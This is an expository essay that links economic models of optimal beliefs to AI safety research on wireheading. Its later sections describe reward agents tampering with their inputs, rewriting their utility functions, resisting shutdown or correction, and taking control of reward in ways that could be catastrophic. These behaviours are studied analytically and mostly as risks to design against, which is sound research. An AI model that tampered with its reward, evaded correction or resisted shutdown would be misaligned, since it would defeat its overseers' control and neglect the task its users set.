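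Brunnermeier and Parker ask which beliefs would make a person's life go best on average if anticipation counts. In the simplest case there are two periods. She chooses an act in the first, guided by her beliefs, and lives with the result in the second. Let *p*(*s*) be the true probability of a state *s*, *q*(*s*) the probability she believes it has, and *u*(*s*) the utility of the result in that state, given the act she chose. Leaving out a discount factor, her well-being is

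W = ½ [Σ *q*(*s*) × *u*(*s*) + Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*s*)].

The first sum is how good she expects the future to be, which counts because she enjoys the prospect. The second is how good the future will be on average, which her beliefs affect only through her choice. An agent who maximised her own expectations would consider only the first sum, while the agent in a standard model considers only the second. Optimal beliefs are those that maximise W.

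A simplified example shows how the two sums pull against each other. Nadia is waiting to hear about a job in another city. She would value the job at 1, and her true chance of getting it is 0.5. While she waits, hope gives her pleasure worth 0.2*q*, where *q* is her credence that she will get it. She must also decide how many of the arrangements for moving to make in advance. If she gets the job, she will wish she had made all of them, and if she does not, she will wish she had made none. Her loss is the square of the difference between the share she made and the share she will wish she had made. To minimise her expected loss by her own credence, she makes a share *q* of them. By the true odds, her average loss is

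0.5 × (1 − *q*)² + 0.5 × *q*² = 0.25 + (*q* − 0.5)².

She cannot avoid the 0.25, because she has to act before she knows. The cost of a false belief is (*q* − 0.5)². The best credence is therefore the one that maximises

0.2*q* − (*q* − 0.5)²,

which is 0.6. Compared with the accurate credence of 0.5, it brings her an extra 0.02 in hope and costs her 0.01 in bad decisions.

A little optimism benefits her here because the gain in hope grows in proportion to the bias, while the loss from choosing worse grows with its square. An accurate credence already led her to the best choice, and a small departure from that choice makes almost no difference. Raising her credence from 0.5 to 0.51 adds 0.002 in hope, and the loss is only 0.0001. At 0.7, the gain and the loss are both 0.04, so the optimism no longer benefits her.

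Brunnermeier and Parker say that a small bias "typically" makes a person better off, but they mention an exception. Suppose an investor can bet on a fair gamble with two equally likely results. If her beliefs are accurate, she bets nothing and has no winnings to look forward to, so a slight bias gives her no quick gain in pleasure. The argument also assumes that changing a belief does not itself make a person worse off. Nadia's net gain is only 0.01, so if the effort of becoming more hopeful took away 0.02, she would do better to leave her credence alone.

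Maximising expected utility does not lead her to maximise her own expectations, even when anticipation counts towards utility. The next table includes the value of the job, her pleasure in hoping for it and the loss from her arrangements. The first column of results uses the true odds, and the second uses the credence she has come to hold.

| Credence that she will get the job | Expected utility by the true odds | Her own later estimate |
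|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.20 |

If Nadia wanted the highest possible estimate, she would become certain of the job, make all her arrangements, and be worse off on average than if she had stayed realistic. An agent who values the pleasure of hope but also cares about the rest of her life stops at 0.6.

The best bias also depends on the stakes. If mistakes about the move were ten times as harmful, Nadia's best credence would be 0.51. Brunnermeier and Parker predict that beliefs will be more accurate when errors matter more. They cite evidence that professionals such as weather forecasters and people who set published gambling odds make very accurate predictions.

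In their model, people will also buy a lottery ticket at bad odds because it lets them dream of winning. They must hold a ticket to do so, since the model lets people misjudge how likely something is but not believe in the impossible. Consumers overestimate their future income and save too little. They are disappointed on average, but they blame bad luck and do not learn that they were too optimistic. In one example market, a risky asset does well with a probability of 0.75. Every investor is wrong about this probability in equilibrium, with 78 per cent putting it at 0.82 and buying the asset, and the other 22 per cent putting it at 0.38 and betting against it. An investor can be hopeful about her own bet in either direction, and the two beliefs give the same well-being.

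### Tests on patients and in the laboratory

Anticipation may explain why people sometimes avoid free medical information, even when they are not deceiving themselves. Good's theorem, which says that free evidence never lowers expected utility, assumes that a person's beliefs have no value in themselves. Suppose a woman correctly believes that she has an even chance of having a fatal disease. Her peace of mind is worth 7 while she is unsure, but would be worth 10 if she were certain she did not have the disease and 0 if she were certain she did. A conclusive test would give her peace of mind worth 5 on average, so she should refuse it unless the better decisions it allowed would add more than 2 to her expected utility.

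Huntington's disease is close to this example. It is fatal, and the child of an affected parent has an even chance of inheriting it. Emily Oster, Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey studied people at risk in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (2013). The genetic test is perfectly predictive and costs little, but few people take it before they have symptoms. The untested people were too optimistic about their health, and they made decisions such as when to retire as if they did not have the disease, while people who knew they had it behaved quite differently.

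This fits optimal expectations better than it fits explanations in which people act for their own peace of mind but keep accurate beliefs, because someone with an accurate credence of one half would plan for both possibilities.

 

Testing also became more common as people's risk rose. This is a prediction of the model, since the more likely someone is to be ill, the more she loses by planning for a long life. But the study is observational, and people who avoid the test may differ in other ways from those who take it.

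Experiments can isolate the motive better. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (2024), Jan Engelmann and colleagues had 1,714 participants in five experiments identify patterns, some of which could lead to an electric shock or a loss of money. Participants were less likely to identify the threatening patterns correctly, and the effect was stronger when the patterns were more ambiguous. Since the experimenters decided which patterns were threatening, the threat itself must have caused the errors. But the bias disappeared when the patterns led to monetary gains. This is evidence that people distort their beliefs to escape dread, but it gives less support to a model like Nadia's, in which they do so to enjoy hope.

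Tests of the prediction about stakes have had mixed results. Engelmann and colleagues found that paying more for accuracy reduced wishful thinking only when it made participants try harder. Alexander Coutts had tested the prediction directly in *Testing Models of Belief Bias* (2019), by varying what people stood to gain from an event and what they earned for judging its probability accurately. Participants were too optimistic, and higher payments for accuracy did not make them less so. The experiments give more support to the claim that feelings about the future distort beliefs than to the claim that people trade those feelings off against the harm of being wrong.

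### Who knows the true odds

To work out that a credence of 0.6 is best for her, Nadia would have to know that her true chance is 0.5. But if she knows this, her credence is 0.5, and she cannot enjoy the extra hope. It seems that no single agent can know the true odds and also enjoy a false belief about them.

Brunnermeier and Parker reply that nobody consciously chooses these beliefs. They treat the process that turns true probabilities into believed ones as "hard-wired and subconscious", and accept that this makes their theory a model of a divided self. People may remember good outcomes more easily than bad ones, or start out optimistic and think harder only when a mistake would have serious consequences. The person doesn't know her beliefs are biased, so she cannot use the model to correct them.

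The reply answers the objection if the theory is meant to explain what people believe, but Nadia still can't follow the theory as advice. She has to deliberate using the credences she has, and she can't see any bias when she judges by them. Akerlof and Dickens avoid this difficulty because their workers know the danger when they choose an industry, and only afterwards lose that awareness and gain the comfort. Similarly, someone can know what the drug LSQ will do to her beliefs before she takes it.

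The person who knows the truth may also be different from the person comforted by a false belief. Suppose a friend of Nadia's works at the company and knows that her chance is 0.5. If her credence is 0.6, telling her the truth would lower her expected utility by 0.01. If it is 0.9, she loses 0.16 through bad decisions and gains only 0.08 from extra hope, so telling her would raise her expected utility by 0.08. So if nothing else were at stake, such as her trust in him, he should leave her a little too hopeful but correct her if she has begun to count on the job.

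## The view that capable reward-maximisers will delude themselves

Nadia could not make herself more hopeful on purpose, because she would have had to lose sight of her true odds. But an artificial agent that maximises a reward signal can make the signal read 10 while still believing, correctly, that the world is worth 2. Several researchers have argued that a sufficiently capable agent of this kind will do so. According to *Delusion Box*, a wiki entry on the subject, Eliezer Yudkowsky made an early version of the argument about AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reward-maximising agent. He thought AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel instead of doing what its users were trying to train it to do.

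### An agent that can rewrite its observations

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, set out the argument formally, using an agent modelled on AIXI. At each step the agent takes an action *a* and receives an observation *o*. Its history *h* is the record of its actions and observations so far, and a utility function *u* assigns each history a number from 0 to 1. The agent does not know what environment it is in. It has credences about which computer program is producing its observations, and it discards any program that its history contradicts. It then takes the action with the highest value, where

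V(*ha*) = Σ P(*o* | *ha*) × V(*hao*)

V(*h*) = *g* × *u*(*h*) + max V(*ha*).

In this notation, *ha* is the history *h* followed by the action *a*, and *hao* adds the next observation. The first line averages over the observations the agent might receive. The second multiplies the utility of the present moment by a weight *g*, for how much that moment counts, and adds the value of the best next action. No computer could do the full calculation, but Ring and Orseau want to know what an agent with unlimited abilities would do.

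This agent maximises expected utility, but *u* evaluates the agent's record of the world, not the world itself. In the simplest version, the reward agent, each observation contains a reward from 0 to 1, and *u* is the latest reward.

Ring and Orseau then put a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of its environment. Everything the environment sends to the agent passes through the box, which at first changes nothing. But each of the agent's actions includes a program for the box to run, so the agent can make the box send it any observations it likes. The box stands for any way an agent might control its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that issues its reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) called for experiments in which such a box is a natural part of the environment, and suggested a detailed physics simulation where an agent could alter the light waves around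 it to distort what it sees.

The agent has to discover the box for itself. Let P be its credence that there is one, and *r* the average reward it would get by honest work. If it programs the box to report a reward of 1, it expects at least P per step, because it gets 1 if the box exists and cannot get less than 0 if it does not. If it leaves the box alone, it gets *r* if the box exists and at most 1 if it does not, so it expects at most *r*P + (1 − P). Using the box is therefore sure to be better once

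P > *r*P + (1 − P),

which rearranges to P > 1/(2 − *r*). With an honest reward of 0.8, the agent will use the box by the time its credence reaches 1/1.2, or about 0.83. With an honest reward of 0.99, the threshold is about 0.99.

These thresholds are high because they are based on the assumption that a world without a box would bring a perfect reward. If honest work would bring 0.8 there too, refusing is worth only 0.8, and any credence above 0.8 is enough to favour trying the box. The agent might even be able to do its honest work while sending a program to a box that may not exist. Trying the box is then worth P + 0.8 × (1 − P), which is more than 0.8 for any P above 0.

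Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, takes self-delusion seriously but remarks that Ring and Orseau's arguments "are not complete proofs". Ring and Orseau themselves offer "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems. Their inequality determines what the agent does once P is high. The most obvious gap is that P rises only if the agent explores, and an agent that earns 0.8 by honest work might never try the actions that would reveal the box. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough. This is reasonable for a capable agent that has been active for a long time, but it does not follow from the agent's utility function.

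### What other agents do with the box

Rewards are not essential to the argument. Ring and Orseau compare the reward agent with three others that plan the same way but have different utility functions.

| Agent | What gives it utility | What it has the box produce |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A high reward in the latest observation | A constant reward of 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that meet its goal, the sooner the better | The shortest series of observations that meets the goal |
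| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | A predictable series of observations |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible environments | Nothing, or nothing for long |

The goal-seeking agent's utility halves with every step of delay. Suppose it could fake the observations it needs in one step, but would take five steps to reach the goal honestly. Faking is worth at least P × 1/2, where P is the agent's credence, and honest work is worth 1/32, so the agent will use the box if P is above 1/16.

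A prediction-seeking agent makes mistakes while it learns about a complicated world, but it needs fewer of them to learn that it has a box than to learn how everything else works. Once it has learned about the box, it can use it to feed itself an endless sequence of zeros and predict each one correctly.

The knowledge-seeking agent has the opposite aim. Its utility is minus the prior probability of its history, which is the total prior credence of the environments that could have produced that history. Suppose it started with 16 equally likely environments, 8 of them with a box, and has learned only that it has a box. Its utility is then −8/16. The box's output cannot raise this, because the agent wrote the program and would see the same output in all 8 environments. Observing the real environment might rule out all but one of them, which would raise its utility to −1/16, so the agent has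 a reason to leave the box alone.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* adds the condition that the box cannot generate random observations. A box that could toss coins would send the agent unpredictable observations, which would lower the probability of the agent's history just as real discoveries do.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Hibbard objects that its utility function is very specialised, while designers need a way to prevent self-delusion in agents with many different purposes. The objection seems right, because an agent that seeks only knowledge has no more reason to cure a patient than to watch how the disease develops.

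The reward agent makes no mistake, by its own utility function, when it uses the box. Like the hedonist who plugs into the experience machine, it gets more of the only thing it values. It need not have false beliefs, since it can alter the reward and leave the rest of its observations intact. Ring and Orseau compare it to a human drug user who can still reason and take in information. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they observe, so they can no longer observe the world. In each case the designer made the mistake, by wanting something done in the world but giving the agent a utility function it could satisfy by altering its own inputs.

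### An agent that can rewrite its utility function

The delusion box changes an agent's evidence but not the function it uses to evaluate that evidence. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) study agents that can change the function too. At each step, such an agent chooses both an action in the world and its utility function for the next step.

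They call an agent "hedonistic" if it scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. Its value for acting now, at time *t*, is

Q = E[*u*ₜ₊₁(*h*) + γ × V(*h*)],

where *h* is its history after the next observation, *u*ₜ₊₁ is the utility function it has just chosen, and V is the value of continuing from there, worked out in the same way. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later moments count for less. Since every moment is scored by the function the agent then has, a hedonistic agent maximises the sum of its expected perceived utilities.

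Their Theorem 14 is that a hedonistic agent can do no better than to adopt, at every step, a utility function that returns 1 whatever happens. The proof is short. No utility function in the model returns more than 1, so no future can have a value above

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ),

and an agent whose function always returns 1 reaches this limit. If γ is 0.9, the limit is 10. An agent that kept its original function and averaged 0.6 by it would get only 6. The theorem holds whatever action the agent takes in the world, so it may do its original task arbitrarily badly. In the basic version the agent does not allow for the effect of a new utility function on its own later choices, but Everitt and colleagues note that the result also holds for an agent that does.

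They illustrate the theorem with a generally intelligent agent that plays chess through a text interface. The agent types in its moves and receives a description of the board and a reward, which depends on whether its move was legal and whether someone has just won. At first its utility is the latest reward, and its designer expects it to use its intelligence to find good moves. Instead, it finds a bug in the interface that lets it type a command setting its utility function to return 1. A hedonistic agent will enter the command, after which winning at chess makes no difference to its utility and it only has to make sure that nobody changes the function back.

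The agent in the model can do more than a real agent could, since it can make any change to itself at any time and know the result in advance. The theorem also depends on the hedonistic way of scoring the future. If the agent scored the future by its present utility function, it would expect the command to make it lose at chess.

### Why such an agent might care only about survival

An agent that already gets the maximum reward at every step cannot increase it, but could lose it. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance at each step that someone will switch the agent off, after which it gets nothing. With γ at 0.9, its expected total is 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about 5.3. Reducing the danger to 1 per cent would raise this to about 9.2. Only reducing this danger would raise its total, so the agent has a reason to use all its abilities to avoid being switched off.

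Ring and Orseau reach a similar conclusion about the reward agent by letting the environment rewrite the agent's code. In their simplified case, the only program that can replace the agent's own is a "simpleton", which always takes the same action and makes the box output 0. The agent therefore gets a reward of 1 as long as its program is running, and 0 once the simpleton replaces it. Maximising reward then requires the same behaviour as preserving its code, so an observer could not tell the agent from one whose only aim was to survive.

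The reward agent can watch for threats while it uses the box because it has kept its other observations, but the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents cannot. They might look for a safe state before using the box, which Ring and Orseau suggest they could reach by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

Everitt and colleagues are more cautious about the hedonistic agent. They think that in the worst case it would care only about surviving to enjoy its "deluded rewards", and could be hard to stop. But they also allow that it might not care whether anyone shut it down, and they leave the exact conditions open. Theorem 14 shows that the agent will neglect its task, but not whether it will also resist its operators. That depends on details such as how the new utility function treats a future in which the agent is switched off. If it returns 1 for that future too, the agent has no reason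 to prevent shutdown.

### Learning what the reward depends on

Ring and Orseau's reward agent values the signal because they defined its utility that way. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that designing an agent to treat reward as information about what people want would not avoid the problem. When people send the agent a large reward because something in the world pleases them, it may conclude that sending the reward was what pleased them, and no observation can refute this.

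Cohen and Hutter explain the argument with a thought experiment in an article republished by The Decoder. A magic box displays a number from 0 to 1 that accurately reports how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent's past rewards have always matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw. To find out which one determines its reward, the agent can put paper with a different number on it in front of the camera. Its reward will match the paper. This refutes the hypothesis that reward depends on the box, and from then on the agent will try to maximise the number the camera sees. A better measure of goodness would not have prevented this, because the box was already accurate.

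In an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen goes through the six assumptions behind the argument. In plain terms, they are that a sufficiently advanced agent

- will form hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as a human would;
- will plan rationally under uncertainty, and so will see the value of information;
- will not begin with an overwhelming bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended;
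- can test the hypotheses cheaply;
- has some course of action open to it that would give it lasting control of its reward;
- will beat less capable opponents, including humans, in any contest that it is possible to win.

Whether the test with the paper is worthwhile depends heavily on the agent's bias and on how far ahead it looks. Suppose that honest work brings a reward of 0.6 per step, that control of the camera would bring 1, and that the test would lose the agent one step's honest reward. If its credence in the camera hypothesis is 0.01 and it cares about the next 1,000 steps, it expects to gain about 0.01 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 4 from the test and to lose 0.6. If it cares about only 100 steps, the expected gain is 0.4, which is less than the loss. The expected gain is also less than the loss over 1,000 steps if the agent's credence is one in a billion.

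Cohen accepts both exceptions. He thinks an ordinary chess program would never run such a test, because "I get reward for winning at chess" is a far simpler hypothesis than one about a computer on planet Earth that simulates a chess game. Everitt and colleagues' chess player is different because it is generally intelligent and has found a bug. Cohen also expects an agent that cares only about its next few rewards to be safe, but warns that one designed to maximise reward over the next hour might break the clock that ends the hour.

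Designers could also try to teach the agent that the paper does not count, for instance by pressing a button to mark such rewards as mistakes. Cohen replies that the agent could then suppose that reward is whatever the camera sees unless someone presses the button. This hypothesis fits the evidence just as well but is more complicated, and he would like researchers to find out whether enough such complications could stop an agent from considering it.

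If all six assumptions hold, Cohen and Hutter expect a catastrophe. The agent could always use more energy to make its control of the camera a little more secure against asteroids, cosmic rays or interfering humans. It would therefore compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth and win. In a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen assigned credences to the assumptions and put the probability of such a catastrophe above 35 per cent.

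One interviewer suggested that the agent would find it easier to change a line of its own code than to take over the world. Cohen answered that people would notice and might switch it off, so the agent would have to prevent that as well. The same reasoning made survival so important to the agent with a constant reward of 1. It assumes that the agent cares about the distant future and counts being switched off as a loss.

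### Objections to the argument

Alex Turner objected in *Reward is not the optimization target* that people misunderstand what reward does in training. As an interviewer on Hear This Idea put it, training may be more like breeding from whichever dog in each litter does a trick best than like giving a dog treats. The resulting dogs are good at the trick but need not know anything about how the breeder chose them. An agent shaped this way by training might have no interest in its reward.

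Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games. In each game the agent must find out what counts as success, so it must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about its goal. It can then interfere with that observation, whether or not anyone calls it "reward". This is a good reply to the claim that a capable agent could ignore reward altogether, but it does not prove that the agent would want a false score. A person who watches the score to learn the rules of a game may have no use for a false one, and whether the agent is like that person depends on the hypotheses it favours at the start.

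Turner's objection also applies only to some training algorithms. A comment on *When is reward ever the optimization target* quotes his later clarification that his post was about "model-free policy gradient algorithms". These adjust an agent's behaviour directly in response to reward, without having it predict the results of its actions. The agents in the formal arguments choose their actions by predicting the results, so his objection does not refute those arguments, though it gives a reason to doubt that they describe the systems people train.

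Human evolution provides a related objection. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but most people do not make that their aim, and many use contraception. Cohen answers that evolution is slow, responds only to what has actually happened, and has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks. A training algorithm with a model of the world could test an agent's behaviour in imagined situations and correct it before they arose. This forecast may be right about future algorithms, but it does not follow from reward maximisation.

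Another objection is that even if the agent discovers how to control its reward, it need not want to. A monk may believe that a narcotic would feel better than any meditation, and that after taking it he would want nothing else. He can refuse it for that reason, because he judges the future by his current goals. Ring and Orseau's reward agent cannot refuse on these grounds, since its current goal is the reward itself, however it comes about. The hedonistic chess player cannot refuse either, because it scores the future by the goals it will have after changing them.

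## The view that judging by the present utility function removes the incentive

Several researchers have proposed artificial agents that judge the future as the monk does. Such an agent uses its present utility function to score every future it predicts, including those in which it would have different goals or corrupted sensors. It would therefore score JGWeissman's option A as 2, not 10. This works only if the utility function evaluates the world rather than a signal about it, and the agent keeps using that function when it considers changing itself.

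### Utility functions instead of rewards

In *Learning what to value*, Dewey (2011) replaced the reward signal with a utility function that the agent applies to its whole history of actions and observations. According to Everitt and colleagues, he called this "observation-utility maximization". The agent calculates this utility itself, so there is no reward channel for it to take over.

Designers may not know which utility function is the right one, so Dewey also described an agent with a pool of candidates. The agent has a credence in each candidate, which depends on its history. If *h* is a complete history that might follow an action *a*, the value of the action is

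V(*a*) = Σ P(*h* | *a*) × P(*u* | *h*) × *u*(*h*),

where the sum runs over every combination of a history and a candidate *u*. *Value learners & wireheading*, a forum post about this design, gives the example of a drone that is bringing you a sandwich. Whether it should want to reach your home or your workplace depends on where you are. If its credence that you are at home is 0.7 and a correct delivery is worth 1, flying to your home is worth 0.7 and flying to your workplace is worth 0.3. Finding out first is worth 1, less the trouble of finding out, so the drone has a reason to learn what it should want.

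Removing the reward signal does not by itself prevent self-delusion, because a history contains observations, which the agent may be able to fake. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent had a utility function instead of a reward signal, but it still used the delusion box. In principle, a function of the whole history could avoid this, since the history also records the agent's actions. Everitt and colleagues point out that if some fixed sequence of responses reliably achieves the task, the function could give utility only to an agent that has followed it. But a designer who knew that sequence could program the agent to carry it out.

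### Scoring a model of the world

Hibbard proposed a more practical solution, which computes utility in two steps. The agent first infers from its history a model *q* of its environment, which is the program that best explains what it has observed, given what it has done. It then applies its utility function to the states of that model. The history seldom settles exactly what state the world is in, so the agent takes an average:

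*u*(*h*) = Σ P(*z* | *h*, *q*) × *u*(*h*, *z*),

where *z* ranges over the sequences of states that the model might have gone through.

Hibbard took the idea from his own case. His dogs are out of sight as he writes, so he judges how happy they are from his belief that they are resting in the kitchen. If he watches a film, his observations are false, but he knows it is a film and does not revise his beliefs about the dogs.

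One of his examples works like a switch that is either on or off. It stays in one position for four time steps, and then a fair coin toss decides its position for the next four. At each step the agent guesses the next position, and it gets a utility of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. It sees the switch on a display, which it can override to show whatever it likes. An agent that has learned how the switch behaves and watches an honest display will be right on three steps out of four, and half the time on the remaining one:

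0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875.

If the agent permanently overrides the display, it can no longer tell whether the switch is on, so its guesses are right only half the time. But if its utility depended on matching the display instead of the switch, it could set the display to "on" and guess "on" every time, and its guesses would always match.

| What the guess has to match | Utility per step, honest display | Utility per step, overridden display |
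|---|---|---|
| The display | 0.875 | 1 |
| The switch, as the agent models it | 0.875 | 0.5 |

Hibbard's agent leaves the display alone only because it needs the information. It could override the display on three steps out of four without losing anything, provided it looked at the switch just after each toss. Hibbard makes a similar point about deterministic environments, where an agent with an accurate model gains nothing from further observation. Such an agent would also gain nothing from a false display, so it has no incentive either to delude itself or to avoid doing so.

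Hibbard argues from examples and does not prove a general result. Everitt and Hutter add a short proof for a simplified case. They divide each state of the world into the condition of the agent's reward sensor and everything else. If the utility function depends only on everything else, the condition of the sensor does not affect the agent's calculation, so corrupting the sensor cannot raise the value of an action. They also show that even a perfectly accurate model of the world, sensor included, does not by itself remove the incentive. An agent with such a model would still corrupt the sensor, just as a reward-maximiser would, if its utility function returned whatever the sensor reported.

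### Three ways to value a change of goals

An agent with a well-chosen utility function might still replace it. Steve Omohundro had argued in 2008 that an intelligent system will normally protect its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its later versions share them. In their paper on self-modification, Everitt and colleagues ask when this argument holds. They compare the hedonistic agent, which will make its utility function return 1 whatever happens, with two agents that score the future by their present function:

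Q = E[*u*ₜ(*h*) + γ × Vₜ(*h*)].

Here *u*ₜ is the agent's utility function at the time *t* when it chooses, and Vₜ scores all later moments by that same function. The "ignorant" agent assumes that its present policy (its rule for choosing actions) will choose all its later actions. The "realistic" agent predicts that each later action will be chosen by whatever policy it has at that time.

A chess player's present utility function might give 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. If the player keeps this function, its chance of winning is 0.6. If it enters the command that makes every outcome worth 1, its chance falls to 0.1, because it will no longer care which moves it makes.

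| Agent | Function that scores the future | Policy expected to choose later moves | Value of entering the command | Value of playing on | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Either | 1 | 0.6 | Cares only about survival |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present one | 0.6 | 0.6 | Damages itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its present one | The one it will have then | 0.1 | 0.6 | Resists correction |

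Theorem 15 generalises the second row by showing that an ignorant agent is indifferent to changes in its own policy. To prove it, Everitt and colleagues compare two plans that are identical except that one replaces the policy at a certain step. They assume that the environment responds only to what the agent does in the world, so the replacement does not affect the next observation. The agent also expects its present policy to choose its later actions under either plan, so it predicts the same actions with the same probabilities. Because its utility function ignores changes to the agent itself, the predicted histories get the same scores, and the two plans have the same value.

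Indifference to self-modification is dangerous because the agent may modify itself for no reason or for a trivial gain. For Everitt and colleagues, a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer has modified itself. An ignorant rover would risk this to save a minute, because it would expect to drive just as well afterwards.

Theorem 16 concerns the realistic agent. If it starts with an optimal policy, then every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by its original utility function, in every situation it actually reaches. The proof is by induction:

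- The first policy acts optimally, by assumption.
- Suppose that the policy at some later step does so too. It has to choose both an action in the world and a policy for the next step.
- Suppose that the policy it chooses for the next step would respond badly, by the original function, to some observation that might come next.
- The agent could have taken the same action and gone back to its first policy. This would have been at least as good after every observation, and better after that one.
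- The agent gives every possible observation some credence, so going back to the first policy would have had higher expected utility. Its choice was therefore not optimal, which contradicts the second step.

So the next policy must also act optimally, and the same reasoning applies to the one after it. The agent will reject a policy with even a small defect. If a new chess policy were just as good except against one opening, which occurs with probability 0.01, and lowered the chance of winning there by 0.5, adopting it would reduce expected utility by 0.005.

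The theorem allows harmless changes, such as rewriting the program to run faster while making the same moves. It also improves on a result in Hibbard's paper, which assumed that an agent changes its policy only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues admit that the claim that realistic agents do well by their original utility function is "nearly tautological", since that is what they maximise. Their contribution is to show that an agent's ability to modify itself does not undermine this. The proof assumes that the agent knows what each change would do, and a chess player that did not know what the command meant might enter it to find out.

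### Inputs and corrections

Everitt and colleagues note that Theorem 16 covers changes to the utility function but not to its inputs. In their example, the chess player's present utility function values the latest reward, not the game. A realistic version of that player would refuse to change its function to always return 1, but would still have an incentive to alter the chess program to send it a reward of 1 at every step. A designer therefore needs both a function that evaluates the right part of the world, as Hibbard proposed, and an agent that uses its present function to evaluate changes to itself.

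A realistic agent also protects a mistaken utility function as firmly as a good one. Everitt and colleagues demonstrate this in their paper on reward tampering with an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The user wants diamonds and no rocks in a goal area, so she values each diamond there at 1 and each rock at −1. By mistake, the agent starts with these values swapped. The user will correct them if the agent passes her, and the agent can also change them itself by standing on certain tiles. Suppose two rocks and one diamond are within reach.

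| How the agent values the future | What it does | Worth to the user |
|---|---|---|
| By the reward it will receive | Makes rocks and diamonds both worth 1 and collects them all | −1 |
| By its present function, allowing for the effect of a correction | Avoids the user and collects the rocks | −2 |
| By its present function, ignoring the effect of a correction | Lets the user correct it and collects the diamond | 1 |

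The agent in the second row is the realistic one, and with these numbers it does worse for the user than the agent that tampers with its reward. Its present utility function assigns 2 to two rocks and −1 to the diamond it would collect after a correction, so it has a good reason to avoid the user.

The agent in the third row is much like the ignorant agent. It plans as if its present function would govern all its later actions. It therefore predicts the same outcome whether or not the user corrects it, and has no reason to avoid her. This indifference puts a rover at risk, but here it keeps the agent open to correction. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the better design depends on whether protecting the function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it.

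They show this with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it affects. An agent can have an incentive to influence a variable only if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that variable, to a reward that it counts. For the agent in the third row, no such path passes through its later reward functions, because it uses its present function to score every outcome and choose every action in its plan. This result requires the function to be private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could inspect the function, the agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate.

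### Goals that the agent is still learning

A designer who does not trust the initial utility function might want the agent to learn a better one. If learning means replacing the function, a realistic agent will try to prevent this, since the replacement is likely to be a loss by its present function. Dewey's pool of candidate utility functions avoids this problem, because the agent's uncertainty is already part of what it maximises. But his formula weights each candidate by the credence the agent will have in it at the end of its history, which the agent can influence. If a message saying you are at home were enough to settle the drone's utility function, a drone already near your home might send itself the message.

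Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, worked out conditions under which some agents have this incentive, and described an "indifferent" agent that lacks it. Everitt and Hutter illustrate the problem with a chess player that is unsure whether it should win or lose. It has a credence of 2/3 in the true utility function, by which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 in another by which losing is worth 1. It can lose on purpose or steer for a neutral position, which is worth 0 by either function. It can also make its reward sensor show any reading it likes. By its present credences, losing is worth

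2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3,

so it should choose the neutral position. But suppose that it loses and makes the sensor show a reward of 1. Only the second function gives a reward of 1 for losing, so the agent will become certain of that function and will value its loss at 1. If it weights the two functions by its later credences, it will prefer this plan to the neutral position.

The gap between the agent's expected perceived utility and its expected utility is 1 − (−1/3) = 4/3. The agent foresees that its credence in the second function will rise from 1/3 to 1, which could not happen if it conditioned on everything it knew. It knows that the reading will be fake, but its rule for learning about utility functions treats the reading as genuine.

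Everitt and Hutter's remedy, value reinforcement learning, uses two sets of credences about rewards. The first, B, is about what the sensor will show. The second, C, is about what an unrigged sensor would show, given the agent's credences in the candidate functions. The agent may take an action only if B and C agree about the reward in every state the action might lead to. After a loss with a rigged sensor, the probability of a reading of 1 is 1 according to B but 1/3 according to C, so the rule excludes this plan.

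When B and C do agree, the agent cannot expect its credence in any candidate *u* to change. If *r* ranges over the possible rewards in a state *s*,

Σ B(*r* | *s*) × C(*u* | *s*, *r*) = Σ C(*r* | *s*) × C(*u* | *s*, *r*) = C(*u*).

The value of an action then reduces to the average of *u*(*s*), weighted by the agent's present credences in the states and the functions. The agent can still learn from the reward it receives, just as the woman with the medical test could learn from her result.

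The result depends on three assumptions:

- B and C agree whenever the sensor is honest;
- at least one action open to the agent passes the test;
- the sensor stays honest unless the agent corrupts it deliberately.

The third assumption is needed because some corrupted sensors pass the test. Both functions give the neutral position a reward of 0, so a sensor stuck at 0 passes the test in that position. The agent would gain nothing by jamming the sensor, but the rule does not prevent this.

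Designers could meet the first assumption by calculating the agent's credences in the candidate functions from its predictions in a few states where they are sure that the sensor is accurate. In a simulation with 20 states and 10 candidate functions, two well-chosen states were enough. The ordinary reward-maximiser always chose a state in which the sensor falsely showed the maximum reward. Under most settings, the test left the other agent with only states in which the sensor was accurate. The method therefore works in a tiny world with known sensors, but the proof covers only one action followed by one reward, and Everitt and Hutter leave longer sequences open.

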